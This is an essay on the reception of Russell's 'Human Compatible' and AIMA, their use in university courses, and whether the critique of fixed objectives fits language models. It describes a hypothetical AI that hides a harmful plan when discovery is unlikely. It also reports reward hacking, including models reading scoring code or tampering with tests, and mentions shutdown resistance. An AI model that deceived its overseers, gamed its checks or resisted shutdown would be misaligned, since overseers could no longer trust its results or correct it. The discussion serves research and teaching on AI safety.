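He has a point about the cat, since a more intelligent robot would probably have worked out how much the family loved it. But the cancer machine may know that nobody wants a tumor. Its objective counts only how quickly it finds a cure, so this knowledge gives it no reason to stop.

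Refusing to call the cancer machine intelligent doesn't make it less dangerous. All four premises of Russell's argument still hold if one replaces "intelligent" with "good at achieving its objective" throughout. Russell and Norvig make a similar point in the textbook when they deny that a chess machine's blackmail would be "unintelligent" or "insane." This reads like an answer to Leslie, though they may have written it before his review appeared.

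Leslie's conclusion is closer to Russell's than Leslie acknowledged. He argued that the real control problem is reining in the people who build increasingly autonomous systems under a "misguided definition of intelligence that Russell himself champions." But Russell's complaint about the standard model is that AI researchers applied this definition to machines.

Still, Russell keeps the idea of intelligence as the pursuit of objectives and changes only whose objectives count. That won't satisfy critics like Leslie, who thinks intelligence demands continual self-reflection and can't be treated as an engineering problem. Vernon similarly objected that the cognitive science behind AI tends to reduce intelligence to decision-making and leaves out the imaginative intelligence of Jane Austen or Bach. These are reasonable complaints about a theory of the human mind, but they matter less to an argument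 about what a powerful optimizer would do.

### Mitchell and the machine without common sense

Melanie Mitchell's *New York Times* reply of October 31, 2019, *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, took up one of Russell's examples, in which an AI system that controls the climate is given the job of restoring carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels and decides that the solution is to reduce the human population to zero. Mitchell found it strange to imagine a machine with more general wisdom and better social skills than any human but without humanlike common sense.

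Understanding people would not be enough to prevent this, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the drastic plan scores 100 if it succeeds and a milder plan scores 70. If people discover the drastic plan in time, they stop it, and the machine scores 0. A machine that doesn't understand people announces the drastic plan and fails. A machine that understands them knows they would object, so it pursues the drastic plan in secret if the chance of discovery is below 30 percent, and otherwise settles for the milder one. Its understanding makes it behave well when people are likely to catch it, but more dangerous when they aren't. Their objection never counts as a reason in itself, because the objective covers only carbon dioxide.

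Mitchell also argues that human intelligence is strongly integrated, so that emotions, desires and a sense of self can't easily be separated from the rest. If people ever create a machine with general intelligence, she expects its objectives to develop along with its other qualities rather than simply be inserted, because it will be embedded in human society and culture. She says general intelligence "cannot exist" without common sense, values and social judgment, so these will temper how the machine pursues its objectives.

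Mitchell denies that a machine with general intelligence could know what people want without being built to pursue it, so drawing that distinction doesn't refute her argument. She is rejecting Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, but she acknowledges that she "can't prove" her view that general intelligence can't be isolated from apparent human shortcomings such as emotions and irrational biases.

She supports it with a passage from *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, in which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter asks whether a thinking computer could add fast and answers "perhaps not." People's neurons constantly do complex calculations, but people can't use them directly to add up a grocery bill. A thinking machine might likewise be unable to use its own fast circuits directly, though it could presumably use a calculator, as people do.

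Human beings provide evidence on both sides. Children seem to acquire common sense and values together while growing up among other people. But good con artists understand their victims well and use that understanding to rob them. Mitchell could reply that con artists are exceptions and still have some values, but Russell is worried about an exception with superhuman abilities.

Even if Mitchell is right about how a machine would acquire its objectives, people might not be safe. Children who grow up in the same society become adults with their own objectives, which often conflict. A machine that developed like a person wouldn't pose the King Midas problem, because nobody would have specified its objectives, but it would still pose the gorilla problem, because people would be living alongside a more capable machine whose objectives they hadn't chosen.

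Mitchell also wrote that machines with general intelligence were "many decades, if not centuries" away. In 2019, Russell didn't expect them soon either, though his tone had changed by 2023. Their arrival date affects how urgent the problem is, but not whether values come with intelligence.

### How many people should work on it, and when

In *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, a review for *Physics Today*, Kanta Dihal (2020) admired the writing and thought the book gave one of the clearest available explanations of the ideas behind AI. She mainly objected that too many people were writing about superintelligence and too few about more pressing issues, such as algorithmic injustice. Like Leslie, she wanted more about the benefits of AI, such as better weather forecasts.

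Dihal led a project at Cambridge on the stories people tell about AI. She wrote that today's children faced a significantly lower risk from superintelligence than from a world war or catastrophic global warming that would leave them rubbing sticks together. She may be right, but another researcher wouldn't necessarily do more good by studying global warming, which far more people were already working on. Dihal accepted that a few brilliant people should study superintelligence, but stressed "a few." She and Russell therefore disagree partly about how many people are enough, and neither gives a number.

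In *Russell's Human Compatible*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson doubts that Russell is asking for only a few people to work on the problem. He points out that Russell seems relaxed in some places, giving his own timeline as about eighty years and quoting with approval Scott Alexander's remark that believers and skeptics both want a couple of bright people to start on it. Elsewhere in the book, Russell wants AI and related fields to abandon fixed objectives altogether, which Hanson describes as a huge and expensive change. Instead of letting a GPS minimize travel time, Hanson says, engineers would have to build systems that infer everyone's preferences about everything and use those preferences in every automated decision.

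This overstates what Russell asks for. He accepts fixed objectives if they cover everything a machine can affect, so most route planners could stay as they are. But Hanson is right that the change would be enormous for general-purpose systems, and that a reader could finish the book without realizing it.

Hanson also thought it was too early to start. Advanced AI might consist of many small services, as the engineer Eric Drexler had proposed, and fixed objectives might then be safe by Russell's own standard because no single service could affect very much. Russell had used the comparison of an asteroid, but Hanson thought a better one was a vague warning about nuclear weapons in 1500, when nobody could have done much about them. He preferred to save resources and wait, because people would know much more a decade before the danger arrived.

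Whether waiting is wise depends on how long the work takes and how much early work is worth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the problem takes 20 years of well-informed work, and that people know enough to do such work only in the last 10 years before they need a solution. If they wait until then, they finish half of it. If a year of earlier, less informed work is worth a quarter as much, 40 years of it would make up the other half. Hanson is right if early work is worth nothing, as it would have been in 1500. But researchers had already produced the off-switch game by the time he wrote, which suggests that early work on AI is worth something, though how much depends on how closely future machines resemble the ones in the game.

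### Did Russell exaggerate present-day harms?

Leslie and Dihal were skeptical about superintelligence but praised Russell's discussion of how AI is currently misused. By contrast, Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex review endorsed the argument about superintelligence but worried about the chapter on misuse, which covers surveillance, deepfakes, biased algorithms and lost jobs.

Alexander thought the evidence for several of these harms was weak. Deepfakes had been available for a couple of years, and he thought nothing worse had come of them than teenagers making pornography. This too quickly dismisses something that can badly hurt the person in the video. He argued more convincingly against predictions that a fake video could start a nuclear war, since a forged memo could in principle do that too, and commanders don't launch missiles because of a memo. He also doubted that social media feeds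 were radicalizing their users, and later studies have mostly found smaller effects than Russell described.

Alexander acknowledged that Russell seemed to appreciate most of these objections, but thought only a careful reader would notice. Russell had made superintelligence sound normal partly by building on fears readers already had from the news. If some of those fears later looked silly, people might ask why they should believe the same scientists about superintelligence. Alexander partly dismissed this worry because the public rarely seems to punish anyone for being wrong, but he still felt uneasy.

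In a comment below the review, Zack M. Davis argued that Alexander was thinking too much about reputation. Readers can combine a writer's evidence with whatever else they know and decide for themselves if it is the evidence that actually convinced the writer, but not if the writer chose it to be persuasive, even if the conclusion is true. This is a fair test to apply to Russell, who had become concerned about AI's long-term effects well before feeds were an issue. But Russell may have believed what he wrote about feeds, in which case his mistake was trusting weak evidence, not misleading readers about his reasons.

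### Would the remedy work?

Reviewers who knew the forum discussions spent more time on Russell's proposed replacement for the standard model. Peter McCluskey, who blogs as Bayesian Investor, gave it a 5 or 10 percent chance of being a good solution and thought that was enough to justify a fair amount of research. Russell mostly convinced him that machines built on the three principles would be relatively safe, but he doubted whether anyone could build them quickly enough to compete with less safe designs.

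Engineers know how to give a machine an objective by showing it many correct answers or by defining a reward that is easy to measure. It is much less clear how to make "human preferences" the objective before the machine has learned what a human or a preference is. McCluskey worried that the machine might treat its current prediction of people's preferences as the objective itself. It might predict that King Midas would be happier if everything he touched turned to gold, adopt that as its goal, and then resist learning that he regretted his wish. This can't happen in an assistance game, because the mathematics keeps the estimate separate from the preferences. McCluskey asked how to keep them separate in a system that engineers actually train.

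He also asked how standard the standard model really was, since he could find few people defending it. One reader answered that researchers hadn't chosen it deliberately but had adopted it because almost every algorithm the field produces needs some specification of the goal. The exception the reader knew of was research on human-robot interaction, where objectives are notoriously hard to write down. The answer supports Russell's description of the field, but also McCluskey's view that researchers hadn't been foolish. Uncertainty about objectives would have made the AI systems of 2019 more complicated without much obvious benefit.

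Alexander picked out an example from the book of how hard it is to choose a machine's starting beliefs. A robot gets excellent evidence that someone values a paperclip at 80 cents, but she values it at that price only on weekends and at 12 cents on weekdays. If the robot's starting beliefs leave out the possibility that the day matters, no amount of evidence will teach it this. If they include every possible distinction, the robot learns only what she wanted at 12:08 a.m. on January 14 while standing in her bedroom. Shah reported that Russell's answer is to start with simple possibilities and add more complicated ones when the simple ones stop fitting the evidence. Shah thought this could work in principle but might take too much computation.

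Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout and had worked at Russell's center for two summers, worried about how many parts of the design have to work. The machine must identify the person it serves, model her mistakes and work out what she believes, all while learning what she wants. An error in any of these could lead it to serve the preferences of something that isn't quite her. He compared this with a machine that predicts how a person would rate each possible action after long thought, then takes the action with the highest predicted rating. His intuition was that errors in those predictions would almost never turn the machine against her.

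That may be too optimistic. A machine that searches through enough actions will tend to find ones whose ratings it has overestimated, which is the familiar problem of a strong optimizer with an imperfect objective. Turner later added a note to his review, saying that the review rests on a misconception because it treats reward functions as specifying a machine's goals. He now thinks that rewards shape a machine during training without becoming its goal.

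Shah agreed with much of the book, especially its move away from the standard model. He wasn't a neutral reader, since he was a doctoral student at Russell's center when AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* took place in August 2019, but he concentrated on disagreements. The book gives the impression that a machine with the right objective would be safe, at least if it serves only one person. Shah expected other problems, particularly if powerful AI came from learning alone, without the conceptual breakthroughs that Russell thought necessary. He also thought it would be extremely hard to build a completely accurate model of how behavior reflects preferences. For example, an observer who saw him writing his summary would be wrong to conclude that he had decided against becoming a firefighter, because the option hadn't occurred to him.

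Shah and Hanson both questioned Russell's views on machines that serve different people. Russell rejects a robot that is loyal only to its owner, Harriet, because it would find legal ways to benefit her at everyone else's expense, such as cutting in line. He also rejects a robot that cares equally about everyone, because it would leave her to help people in greater need, so nobody would buy it. He therefore suggests that the robot give Harriet's interests some extra weight. Hanson objected that any extra weight could lead the robot to steal for her.

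If the robot counts each dollar Harriet gains as *k* dollars and each dollar a stranger loses as one, stealing $100 for her has a net value of 100*k* − 100, which is positive for any *k* above 1. If the theft also causes the stranger distress worth $20, the net value is positive only when *k* is above 1.2. Hanson's objection is therefore slightly too strong, but a robot loyal enough to sell well might easily have a *k* above 1.2.

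Hanson himself answered that most people would have such robots, and that the robots would watch one another for cheating, much as people do now. Shah had suggested something similar, but added that the outcome depends on whether AI makes it easier to break social norms or to catch those who break them.

### Russell as a messenger

Alexander thought Russell's book was important partly as "crystallized proof" that top scientists now considered AI safety worth writing books about. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had played that role since 2014, but Bostrom was a philosopher, and he had filled his book with outlandish scenarios. Alexander could imagine his mother reading Russell's book and nodding along, never surprised.

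Other readers also gave weight to Russell's standing in the field. McCluskey wrote that Russell had far more relevant prestige than any earlier author on the subject. Turner quoted the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who said the book had made him "a convert to Russell's concerns" and contrasted Russell with "outside alarmists and futurists." The contrast suggests that the same warning from an outsider might not have persuaded Pearl. However, he wasn't a distant observer, as he later contributed to the fourth edition of AIMA.

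A review in The Spectator Australia shows the same effect more starkly. It covered *Human Compatible* together with a book by the science writer Tom Chivers about the Rationalists, the online community that grew up around LessWrong. The reviewer wondered whether the Rationalists were another movement predicting the end of the world, then described Russell as "not among the cultists" and his book as better reasoned and more orderly. Russell's book may well have been both, but much of its case for danger had already appeared in the Rationalists' writing, so the ideas can't entirely explain the difference in reception.

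The Next Web also began its review by admitting that warnings of a robot apocalypse are easy to dismiss, then vouched for Russell's knowledge of the field. Dihal retells a story of Russell's that shows a drawback of such prominence. At a World Economic Forum meeting, Russell said, strictly off the record, that superintelligent AI might arrive within his children's lifetime. Less than two hours later, the *Daily Telegraph* published his remark with pictures of rampaging Terminator robots.

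An expert's endorsement is some evidence for readers who can't judge an argument themselves. But LeCun, Ng and Brooks were eminent too, and Mitchell is also a professor of computer science. A reader could tell from credentials alone that the danger was a respectable topic, but not which side was right.

### What seemed new

How original readers found the book depended largely on what else they had read. Robin Lovelace (2021), in *Human compatible book review*, called it "outstanding and original" and said it was the first book he had read on the subject. Vernon thought its "novel suggestions" would interest both specialists and general readers. Alexander warned people who had been following the subject that much of it would be familiar. He thought the exciting part for them was the research on assistance games that Russell's group had done since *Superintelligence*.

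Alexander also wondered whether Russell made the danger sound ordinary through skill or just by describing how he had come to believe in it himself, after a career among cautious researchers instead of futurists. Someone who had talked with Russell replied that the second explanation was mostly true. If so, the book's tone is a little more evidence that he reached the argument partly on his own.

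Russell saw the novelty differently. In a podcast that Shah summarized, he said his book differed from *Superintelligence* and *Life 3.0* by explaining how existing AI works, including the standard model, and by proposing a technical solution. Shah took up the first point when he endorsed the new definition, as did Davis when he noticed that the fourth edition of AIMA now made the case itself. Most reviewers of *Human Compatible*, however, treated the textbook only as proof of Russell's standing. Even that didn't impress McCluskey, who had skimmed AIMA and suspected that it taught what academics liked rather than what was getting results. He guessed that people would learn more from *Deep Learning*, a textbook by Ian Goodfellow, Bengio and Aaron Courville.

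The two reviewers who wrote for scientific magazines both had trouble with the new definition. Leslie treated Russell as a champion of the old one. Dihal warned that Russell's definition of intelligence might confuse readers, then quoted his statement that machines are "beneficial" to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve people's objectives. That statement describes the goal Russell wants AI researchers to adopt in place of intelligence as they have defined it, not a definition of intelligence.

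## How instructors used the material in courses

Readers of *Human Compatible* chose to read Russell's argument, but a student can take a whole course based on AIMA without reading the pages that contain it. There is plenty of evidence that universities adopted AIMA, and some that instructors assigned its passages on uncertain objectives. The only sign of graded work on the new framework comes from a graduate course that Russell helped to teach.

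### What the adoption figures count

Counts of the universities that use AIMA have risen from 1,200 to 1,300 and, by 2023, to more than 1,500. These totals don't separate the editions, so a university where students read old copies of the third edition counts the same as one where they read the fourth. They also don't distinguish a required course with hundreds of students from a small elective, or a required textbook from a recommended one.

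Instructors may have chosen the fourth edition of Russell and Norvig for new material other than its critique of the standard model. Pearson's page for the Global Edition promotes new sections on causality, transfer learning and Monte Carlo search. "Safe AI" comes last in a list that starts with privacy, fairness and the future of work. Only about 18 pages of the book deal with the new framework, so an instructor could assign most of the book without assigning them.

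### Two versions of one Berkeley course

In spring 2021, Russell and the computer scientist Dawn Song taught CS 188, Berkeley's introductory AI course, using the fourth edition. In the first lecture, they defined a rational agent as one that maximizes its expected utility. At the end of the lecture, they asked what would happen if AI succeeded and warned of "AI that is incredibly good at achieving something other than what we really want." They then listed five fields that assume utility is fixed and known, and presented Russell's three principles as "a new model for AI."

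Students heard the whole critique on the first day, from the person who had made it. The lecture does not show whether any of the graded work covered uncertain objectives. Projects counted for 25 percent of the grade, homework for 20, the midterm for 20 and the final exam for 35.

That fall, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel taught the same course, CS 188, with slides adapted from earlier years. They defined "rational" as "maximally achieving pre-defined goals," which is the standard model (Dragan and Abbeel, 2021). Their first lecture also covered what to worry about and how to fix it. They recommended AIMA for further reading but warned that it was not a course textbook and that their presentation might not follow it.

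Dragan and Abbeel had written the papers on assistance games and the off-switch game with Russell, so they knew his objection to pre-defined goals. They may have thought that beginners should study known objectives before uncertain ones, since most of the course is about search, planning, reinforcement learning and probability, or they may simply have kept a definition from the old slides. Two groups of students took the same course at the same university within a year and began with different accounts of what AI is for.

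Berkeley's graduate students covered the material much more extensively. In a research course on learning and decision making that fall, Abbeel and Russell (2021) spent the week of October 5 on inverse reinforcement learning and the October 12 session on its cooperative version. The readings for that session included the original paper on assistance games, the off-switch game, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's work on omitted attributes. On October 14, students presented papers on alternatives, including one on learning a reward model from people's feedback. Homework due on October 29 covered weeks 4 to 7, which included both sessions according to the calendar.

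This is the clearest sign of graded work on the new framework, though the schedule doesn't list the questions. Abbeel and Russell told students that the homework would have them explore new ideas instead of looking for a single correct answer. They also assigned work that didn't support Russell. The readings for the last session included "Reward Is Enough," in which David Silver, Richard Sutton and two co-authors argue that maximizing reward is enough to produce intelligence.

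But the students read research papers rather than AIMA, and one of their teachers had helped write several of those papers. The course is evidence that the material can be taught, but it gives little indication of how an instructor with no connection to Russell would use the textbook.

### Six introductory courses elsewhere

The courses in this table are a small, non-random sample from instructors who put their materials online, and who may differ from those who don't. The sample includes an unnamed summer course, an eight-week course built on the fourth edition's slides, a set of lecture materials for Russell and Norvig's book, the *Schedule* for a course at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, a reading list from Rome called *Course Material*, and homework by Prabh in *CSE 518*.

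| Course | Edition of AIMA | Relevant reading | When | Exercises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer course, 2021 | Fourth | Sections 1.1, 27.1 and 27.2 | First day | Six assignments, none on uncertain objectives by topic |
| Lecture materials for Russell and Norvig | Fourth, judging by its chapters | Chapter 1, with ethics and safety from Chapter 27 | First module | Slides but no code |
| UMBC, spring 2023 | Unclear | Chapter 1 | First class | Unclear |
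| Rome, 2023–24 (*Course Material*) | Fourth, Global Edition | "Selected chapters" | Unclear | Unclear |
| Eight-week course | Fourth | Slides matched to chapters | Unclear | Problems listed by chapter |
| Prabh, 2023 | Unclear | Chapter 16 | Unclear | Begins with used cars and a coin-tossing game |

The summer course has the most detailed reading list. On the first day its students had to read Section 1.1, which includes "Beneficial machines." They also read the parts of Chapter 27 on the limits of AI and on whether machines can think, but not the part on ethics and safety.

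After that, the assigned reading left out the sections on the new framework. For simple decisions, students read Sections 16.1 to 16.3, but not 16.7, "Unknown Preferences." For reinforcement learning, they read the first five sections of Chapter 22, but not the sixth, on inverse reinforcement learning. Chapter 18, which includes assistance games, wasn't assigned. The homework covered search, games, reinforcement learning, language models, perceptrons and neural networks. A session on AI ethics two days before the final exam had no assigned reading.

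A student who did all this reading would learn on the first day that the standard model is probably wrong in the long run, and then spend the rest of the course using it. That may be a reasonable choice for a course lasting less than six weeks, but it means assigning the introduction is weak evidence that students learned how the replacement works.

The instructor of the Maryland course assigned Chapter 1 for January 31, 2023, but the schedule identifies the book only as "RN," without the edition. Only the fourth edition discusses the danger of fixed objectives in that chapter, so the schedule doesn't show whether the assigned reading included the critique.

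These courses can't reliably be used to estimate a percentage. Even if six courses were picked at random and none set graded work on assistance games, up to about 39 percent of all courses could still do so, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Six courses picked because their materials were easy to find are even weaker evidence.

### Exercises from the third edition

Pearson tells instructors that the exercises for the fourth edition are on the authors' website. The contents list on the public AIMA Exercises site still follows the third edition's chapter numbers, with learning from examples as Chapter 18. The off-switch result is in Chapter 16 of the fourth edition, but the site's *Making Simple Decisions* exercises include no problem about it. Its *Making Complex Decisions* exercises cover game theory but not assistance games.

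The mismatch can confuse students in courses that use the new edition. The eight-week course's site has a set of Chapter 18 exercises, credited to Russell and Norvig, under the fourth edition's title for that chapter, "Multiagent Decision Making." But the first exercise is about how an infant learns to speak, and later ones are about decision trees and perceptrons. A student who has just read about assistance games would find no exercises on them.

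The closest existing problem to the off-switch game is about a used car. A buyer can pay $1,500 for a car that is worth $2,000 in good condition. If the car is in bad condition, it needs $700 of repairs to restore it to that value. The buyer thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the car is good. A $50 test passes 80 percent of good cars and 35 percent of bad ones. Students have to calculate what the test is worth to the buyer.

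Without the test, buying the car brings an average gain of 0.7 × 500 − 0.3 × 200, or $290. The average gain rises to about $389 if the car passes and drops to about $93 if it fails. Because the gain is positive either way, the buyer should buy the car whatever the result, and the test is worthless. The same was true of asking Harriet about the hotel when the assistant estimated that it was worth between +10 and +60 to her, because her answer couldn't change the assistant's decision. A student who has solved the car problem could see the error in the textbook's "if and only if."

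An instructor could turn this into an off-switch problem with a small change. Suppose a program is about to buy the car for someone who already knows its condition. If the program waits for her approval, she accepts the car only when it is good, for an average gain of 0.7 × 500, or $350, which is $60 more than buying at once. The arithmetic is easier than in the original, so difficulty can't explain why there is no such exercise.

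One of the old exercises describes reward hacking by ice hockey teams rather than machines. Teams in the National Hockey League used to get two points for a win and none for a loss, even in overtime. In 1999 officials began giving one point to a team that lost in overtime, because fear of losing had made teams play too cautiously. Students work out when two teams would gain by secretly agreeing to tie in regulation time, so that the game goes to overtime and three points are usually available instead of two.

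In the exercise, 78 percent of games end in regulation time, and overtime produces a winner 90 percent of the time. Two equally good teams can expect about 1.10 points each if they play honestly and 1.45 each if they arrange a tie. After the change, more overtime games had a winner, as the officials wanted, but the share of games going to overtime also rose by 3.6 percent. Students have to consider whether this increase suggests collusion. The exercise is good for teaching how a reward can go wrong, but it doesn't cover what an agent should do if it suspects its own reward is wrong.

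Another exercise, in *Philosophical Foundations*, has students imagine that AI has succeeded completely and consider what this would mean for remarks by the computer scientist Alan Perlis about God and the difference between living and nonliving things. The exercise does not cover whether such success would be dangerous.

### Courses about AI safety

Instructors who teach AI safety can spend more time on the argument, but they don't need to take it from Russell's books. *I designed an AI safety course (for a philosophy department)* describes a new course that began in August 2023. In the first week, students had to read pages 1 to 27 of AIMA and the first 16 pages of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. If they used the fourth edition of AIMA, those pages included "Beneficial machines," but the instructor assigned them to introduce AI in general. The instructor didn't want to just copy the AI Safety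 Fundamentals curriculum, but planned to recommend that course near the end of the semester, hoping that some students would consider careers in AI safety research.

Another instructor, in *About This Course* (2024), divided an alignment course into two halves, one on idealized models of powerful AI, such as a machine that plans perfectly, and one on practical techniques for language models. The instructor acknowledged that real systems would differ from the idealized ones in crucial ways. But such models let people make precise statements, then change the assumptions and see whether the conclusions still hold. This is a good reason to teach the off-switch game to students who may never build anything like it. Researchers learned most from that game by dropping its assumptions that people never make mistakes and know everything the robot knows.

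BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that helps people begin careers in AI safety and similar fields, runs courses outside universities. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, originally designed the alignment course that BlueDot Impact (2023) offered. The course's early units covered artificial general intelligence and then reward misspecification, or giving a machine the wrong reward. Reward misspecification overlaps with Russell's subject, but the unit title doesn't show whose version of the argument students read. It could have been MIRI's, Bostrom's or that of researchers at an AI company.

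It is unclear how often courses assigned *Human Compatible* itself. There is no firm evidence here that BlueDot or student-run groups assigned it, or that later versions of their curricula kept or dropped it, although the book is an obvious choice for a student reading group because it needs no mathematics.

### What the curriculum guidelines require

About once a decade, professional organizations publish guidelines for undergraduate computer science. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the IEEE Computer Society (IEEE-CS) and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published the latest version, *Computer Science Curricula 2023* (CS2023), in 2024. Universities around the world use such guidelines to design their degrees, so a topic in them can reach students whose instructors have no special interest in it.

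ACM, IEEE-CS and AAAI's *Executive Summary* (2024) distinguishes the CS Core, which every graduate must know, from the KA Core, which is for students who study one area in depth. The CS2023 guidelines give AI 16 of the CS Core's 270 hours and recommend another 18 hours for students who specialize in it. The previous guidelines, from 2013, included no AI in the material required of every student.

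The AI section of the guidelines, ACM's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, has no separate item on AI safety, value alignment or uncertain objectives, but the CS Core includes "human autonomy and oversight," grouped with regulations and legal requirements. That is one of six social issues, which share three hours with a practical application of AI and an overview of generative models. If an instructor divided the time equally among the three topics and then among the six issues, oversight would get ten minutes.

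Two other required items come closer to Russell's concern: how to deal with "underspecified or ill-posed problems" when applying AI, and unintended consequences in machine learning. An instructor could easily teach the King Midas problem under either heading, but the guidelines don't require it. Inverse reinforcement learning is an optional topic. The committee added it because a reviewer asked for it, according to ACM's *Version Alpha Revision Report* (2023). Another reviewer wanted the introductory unit to explain why future AI systems must collaborate, but the committee declined because it was saving collaboration for other units.

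In October 2023 the committee asked AAAI's members and AI educators for comments on a later draft. ACM's *Gamma Version Revision Report* (2023) lists the main comments. One commenter complained that the draft looked 20 years old and contained too little deep learning. Several wanted more about ethics, and the committee added an hour to each core for ethics and generative models together. In the listed comments, nobody asked for material on alignment or uncertain objectives. That may mean few people thought of it, but the report leaves out minor comments, and the respondents weren't a random sample of instructors.

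The topic might have fit into the requirement that students learn to describe an AI problem by its characteristics, such as whether the agent can observe its whole environment and whether its actions have predictable results. A commenter wanted to add ethical issues, but the committee refused, arguing that the same abstract problem could arise in a video game or in real life, with very different ethical implications.

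This is a reasonable answer about ethics, but it wouldn't address Russell's point. Whether the machine knows its objective is part of the abstract problem, just like whether it knows its location, and one more line would have added "known or uncertain objective" to the list. Uncertainty about the objective also changes the solution. The route planner, for example, had to ask the driver about tolls before choosing a road.

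The committee had practical reasons to keep the list short. In *Artificial Intelligence in the CS2023 Undergraduate Computer Science Curriculum*, Eaton, who chaired the committee, and Epstein, a member, explain that they wanted the guidelines to work for small colleges and to last ten years in a quickly changing field. They describe the required hours as a minimum and encourage larger programs to do more, so leaving a topic out didn't mean the committee thought nobody should teach it.

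Peter Norvig was also on the committee, so at least one member knew the argument well. The revision reports list comments from outside reviewers but don't show whether he suggested including the argument.

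## Whether the critique fits language models

Russell and Norvig put together the fourth edition of AIMA in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. In ERR Novaator's *TI pioneer*, an interview with Estonia's public broadcaster, Russell points out that the book already explained how to build transformers, the neural networks behind today's chatbots, and how to train them on huge amounts of text. It also printed samples from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that wrote sensible-sounding paragraphs nobody expected to be true. But its main examples of dangerous objectives are a self-driving car and a chess program.

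Whether the argument applies to language models depends on what "objective" means. A route planner chooses roads using the cost function its engineers wrote. Engineers use an objective to train a language model but, as LeCun said of the AI systems of 2019, the finished model runs without it. The engineers could therefore be optimizing something fixed and incomplete while the model pursues something else, or nothing in particular.

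### What each stage of training optimizes

| Stage | Objective | Is it fixed? | Does the trained model pursue it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | Give a high probability to the word that comes next | Yes | Probably not, since it can't influence the text it learns from |
| Learning a reward model | Predict which of two answers a person will choose | Yes, once people have made the choices | The reward model gives scores but takes no actions |
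| Training against the reward model | Write answers that score highly | Usually, while training lasts | Unclear |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Pass an automatic check | Yes | Unclear, though some models act as if they did |

In the first stage, the loss for each word is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. A probability of 50 percent gives a loss of 0.69, and 10 percent gives 2.30. The text already exists, so nothing the model does affects what it will have to predict later. It can't lower its loss by getting people to write more predictable sentences, for example, so the coffee robot is a poor comparison for this stage.

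Next, people compare pairs of answers, and engineers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. If the reward model gives two answers the scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + exp(*r*₂ − *r*₁)). With scores of 2 and 1, this is 73 percent. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that such formulas assume people make random mistakes while pursuing a single numerical reward. Engineers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

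In training on checkable tasks, a program checks whether a math answer is right or whether code passes its tests. Models often take many steps on such tasks, running commands and trying again when something fails, and training rewards early steps that lead to later success. This stage of training is the closest to the standard model. But the reward usually comes at the end of a task, so the objective itself gives the model no incentive to influence what happens afterwards.

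Chatbots also meet part of Russell's own test for escaping the standard model, which is whether the machine receives information about preferences while it is running. Users tell a chatbot what they want, and it can ask them questions, but whether it asks depends on its training. Suppose a request has two possible meanings, with probabilities of 60 and 40 percent, like the patient's two possible wishes. As before, asking serves the user better if it takes little time. But if the reward model scores a correct guess as 1, a wrong one as 0 and any clarifying question as 0.5, guessing the likelier meaning earns 0.6 on average, so training teaches the model to guess.

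### A frozen reward under pressure

The case that Russell's critique fits language models is strongest when engineers train a model against a reward model that has stopped learning. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes the result as a model optimized against a snapshot of preferences, while users and the world keep changing. The snapshot also omits whatever the raters didn't notice or the reward model failed to learn.

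Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as optimization pressure increases. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized language models against the smaller reward models and checked the results with the gold one.

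The gold score rose at first and then fell. When they simply generated *n* answers and kept the one with the highest score, the gold score followed this formula:

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

Here *d* measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's original behavior, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, it would be best to choose from about 147 answers, and choosing from 24 million would be no better than taking the first. Gao and his co-authors proposed the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

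The same rise and fall occurs in language models as in the care home. Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak, while a penalty for moving away from the original model had only the same effect as stopping training early. Russell's fourth premise fits less well with Gao and colleagues' comparison of language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model didn't exploit the reward model any more than the smaller one did, and the performance of both peaked at nearly the same distance from the original model. They compared only two sizes, though, and a more capable model might find exploits that neither could.

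Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied later methods that adjust the language model directly from people's comparisons, with no separate reward model. They found a similar decline when training went too far.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tests a remedy that resembles Russell's. Engineers train several reward models and distrust answers that the models score very differently. Suppose three reward models give one answer scores of 9, 2 and 1, and give another answer scores of 3, 3 and 4. The first answer has the higher average, but an engineer who goes by the lowest score picks the second. This method accounts for uncertainty about the objective, but by Russell's test it still belongs to the standard model if the reward models receive no new information from people.

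### Going after the scorer

Reward hacking means scoring well in a way the designers didn't intend. It has become easier to observe in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had done this in 39 of 128 attempts at AI research tasks (30 percent), but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts at a broader set of software tasks (less than 1 percent). METR suspected that the difference arose partly because the model could read the scoring code in the research tasks, so these figures don't measure a fixed tendency to cheat.

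In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini gave models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions, so a model could pass only by ignoring the instructions or tampering with the tests. GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the time on one version. Stricter instructions reduced cheating, just as they reduced resistance to shutdown in the experiment by Schlatter and his colleagues.

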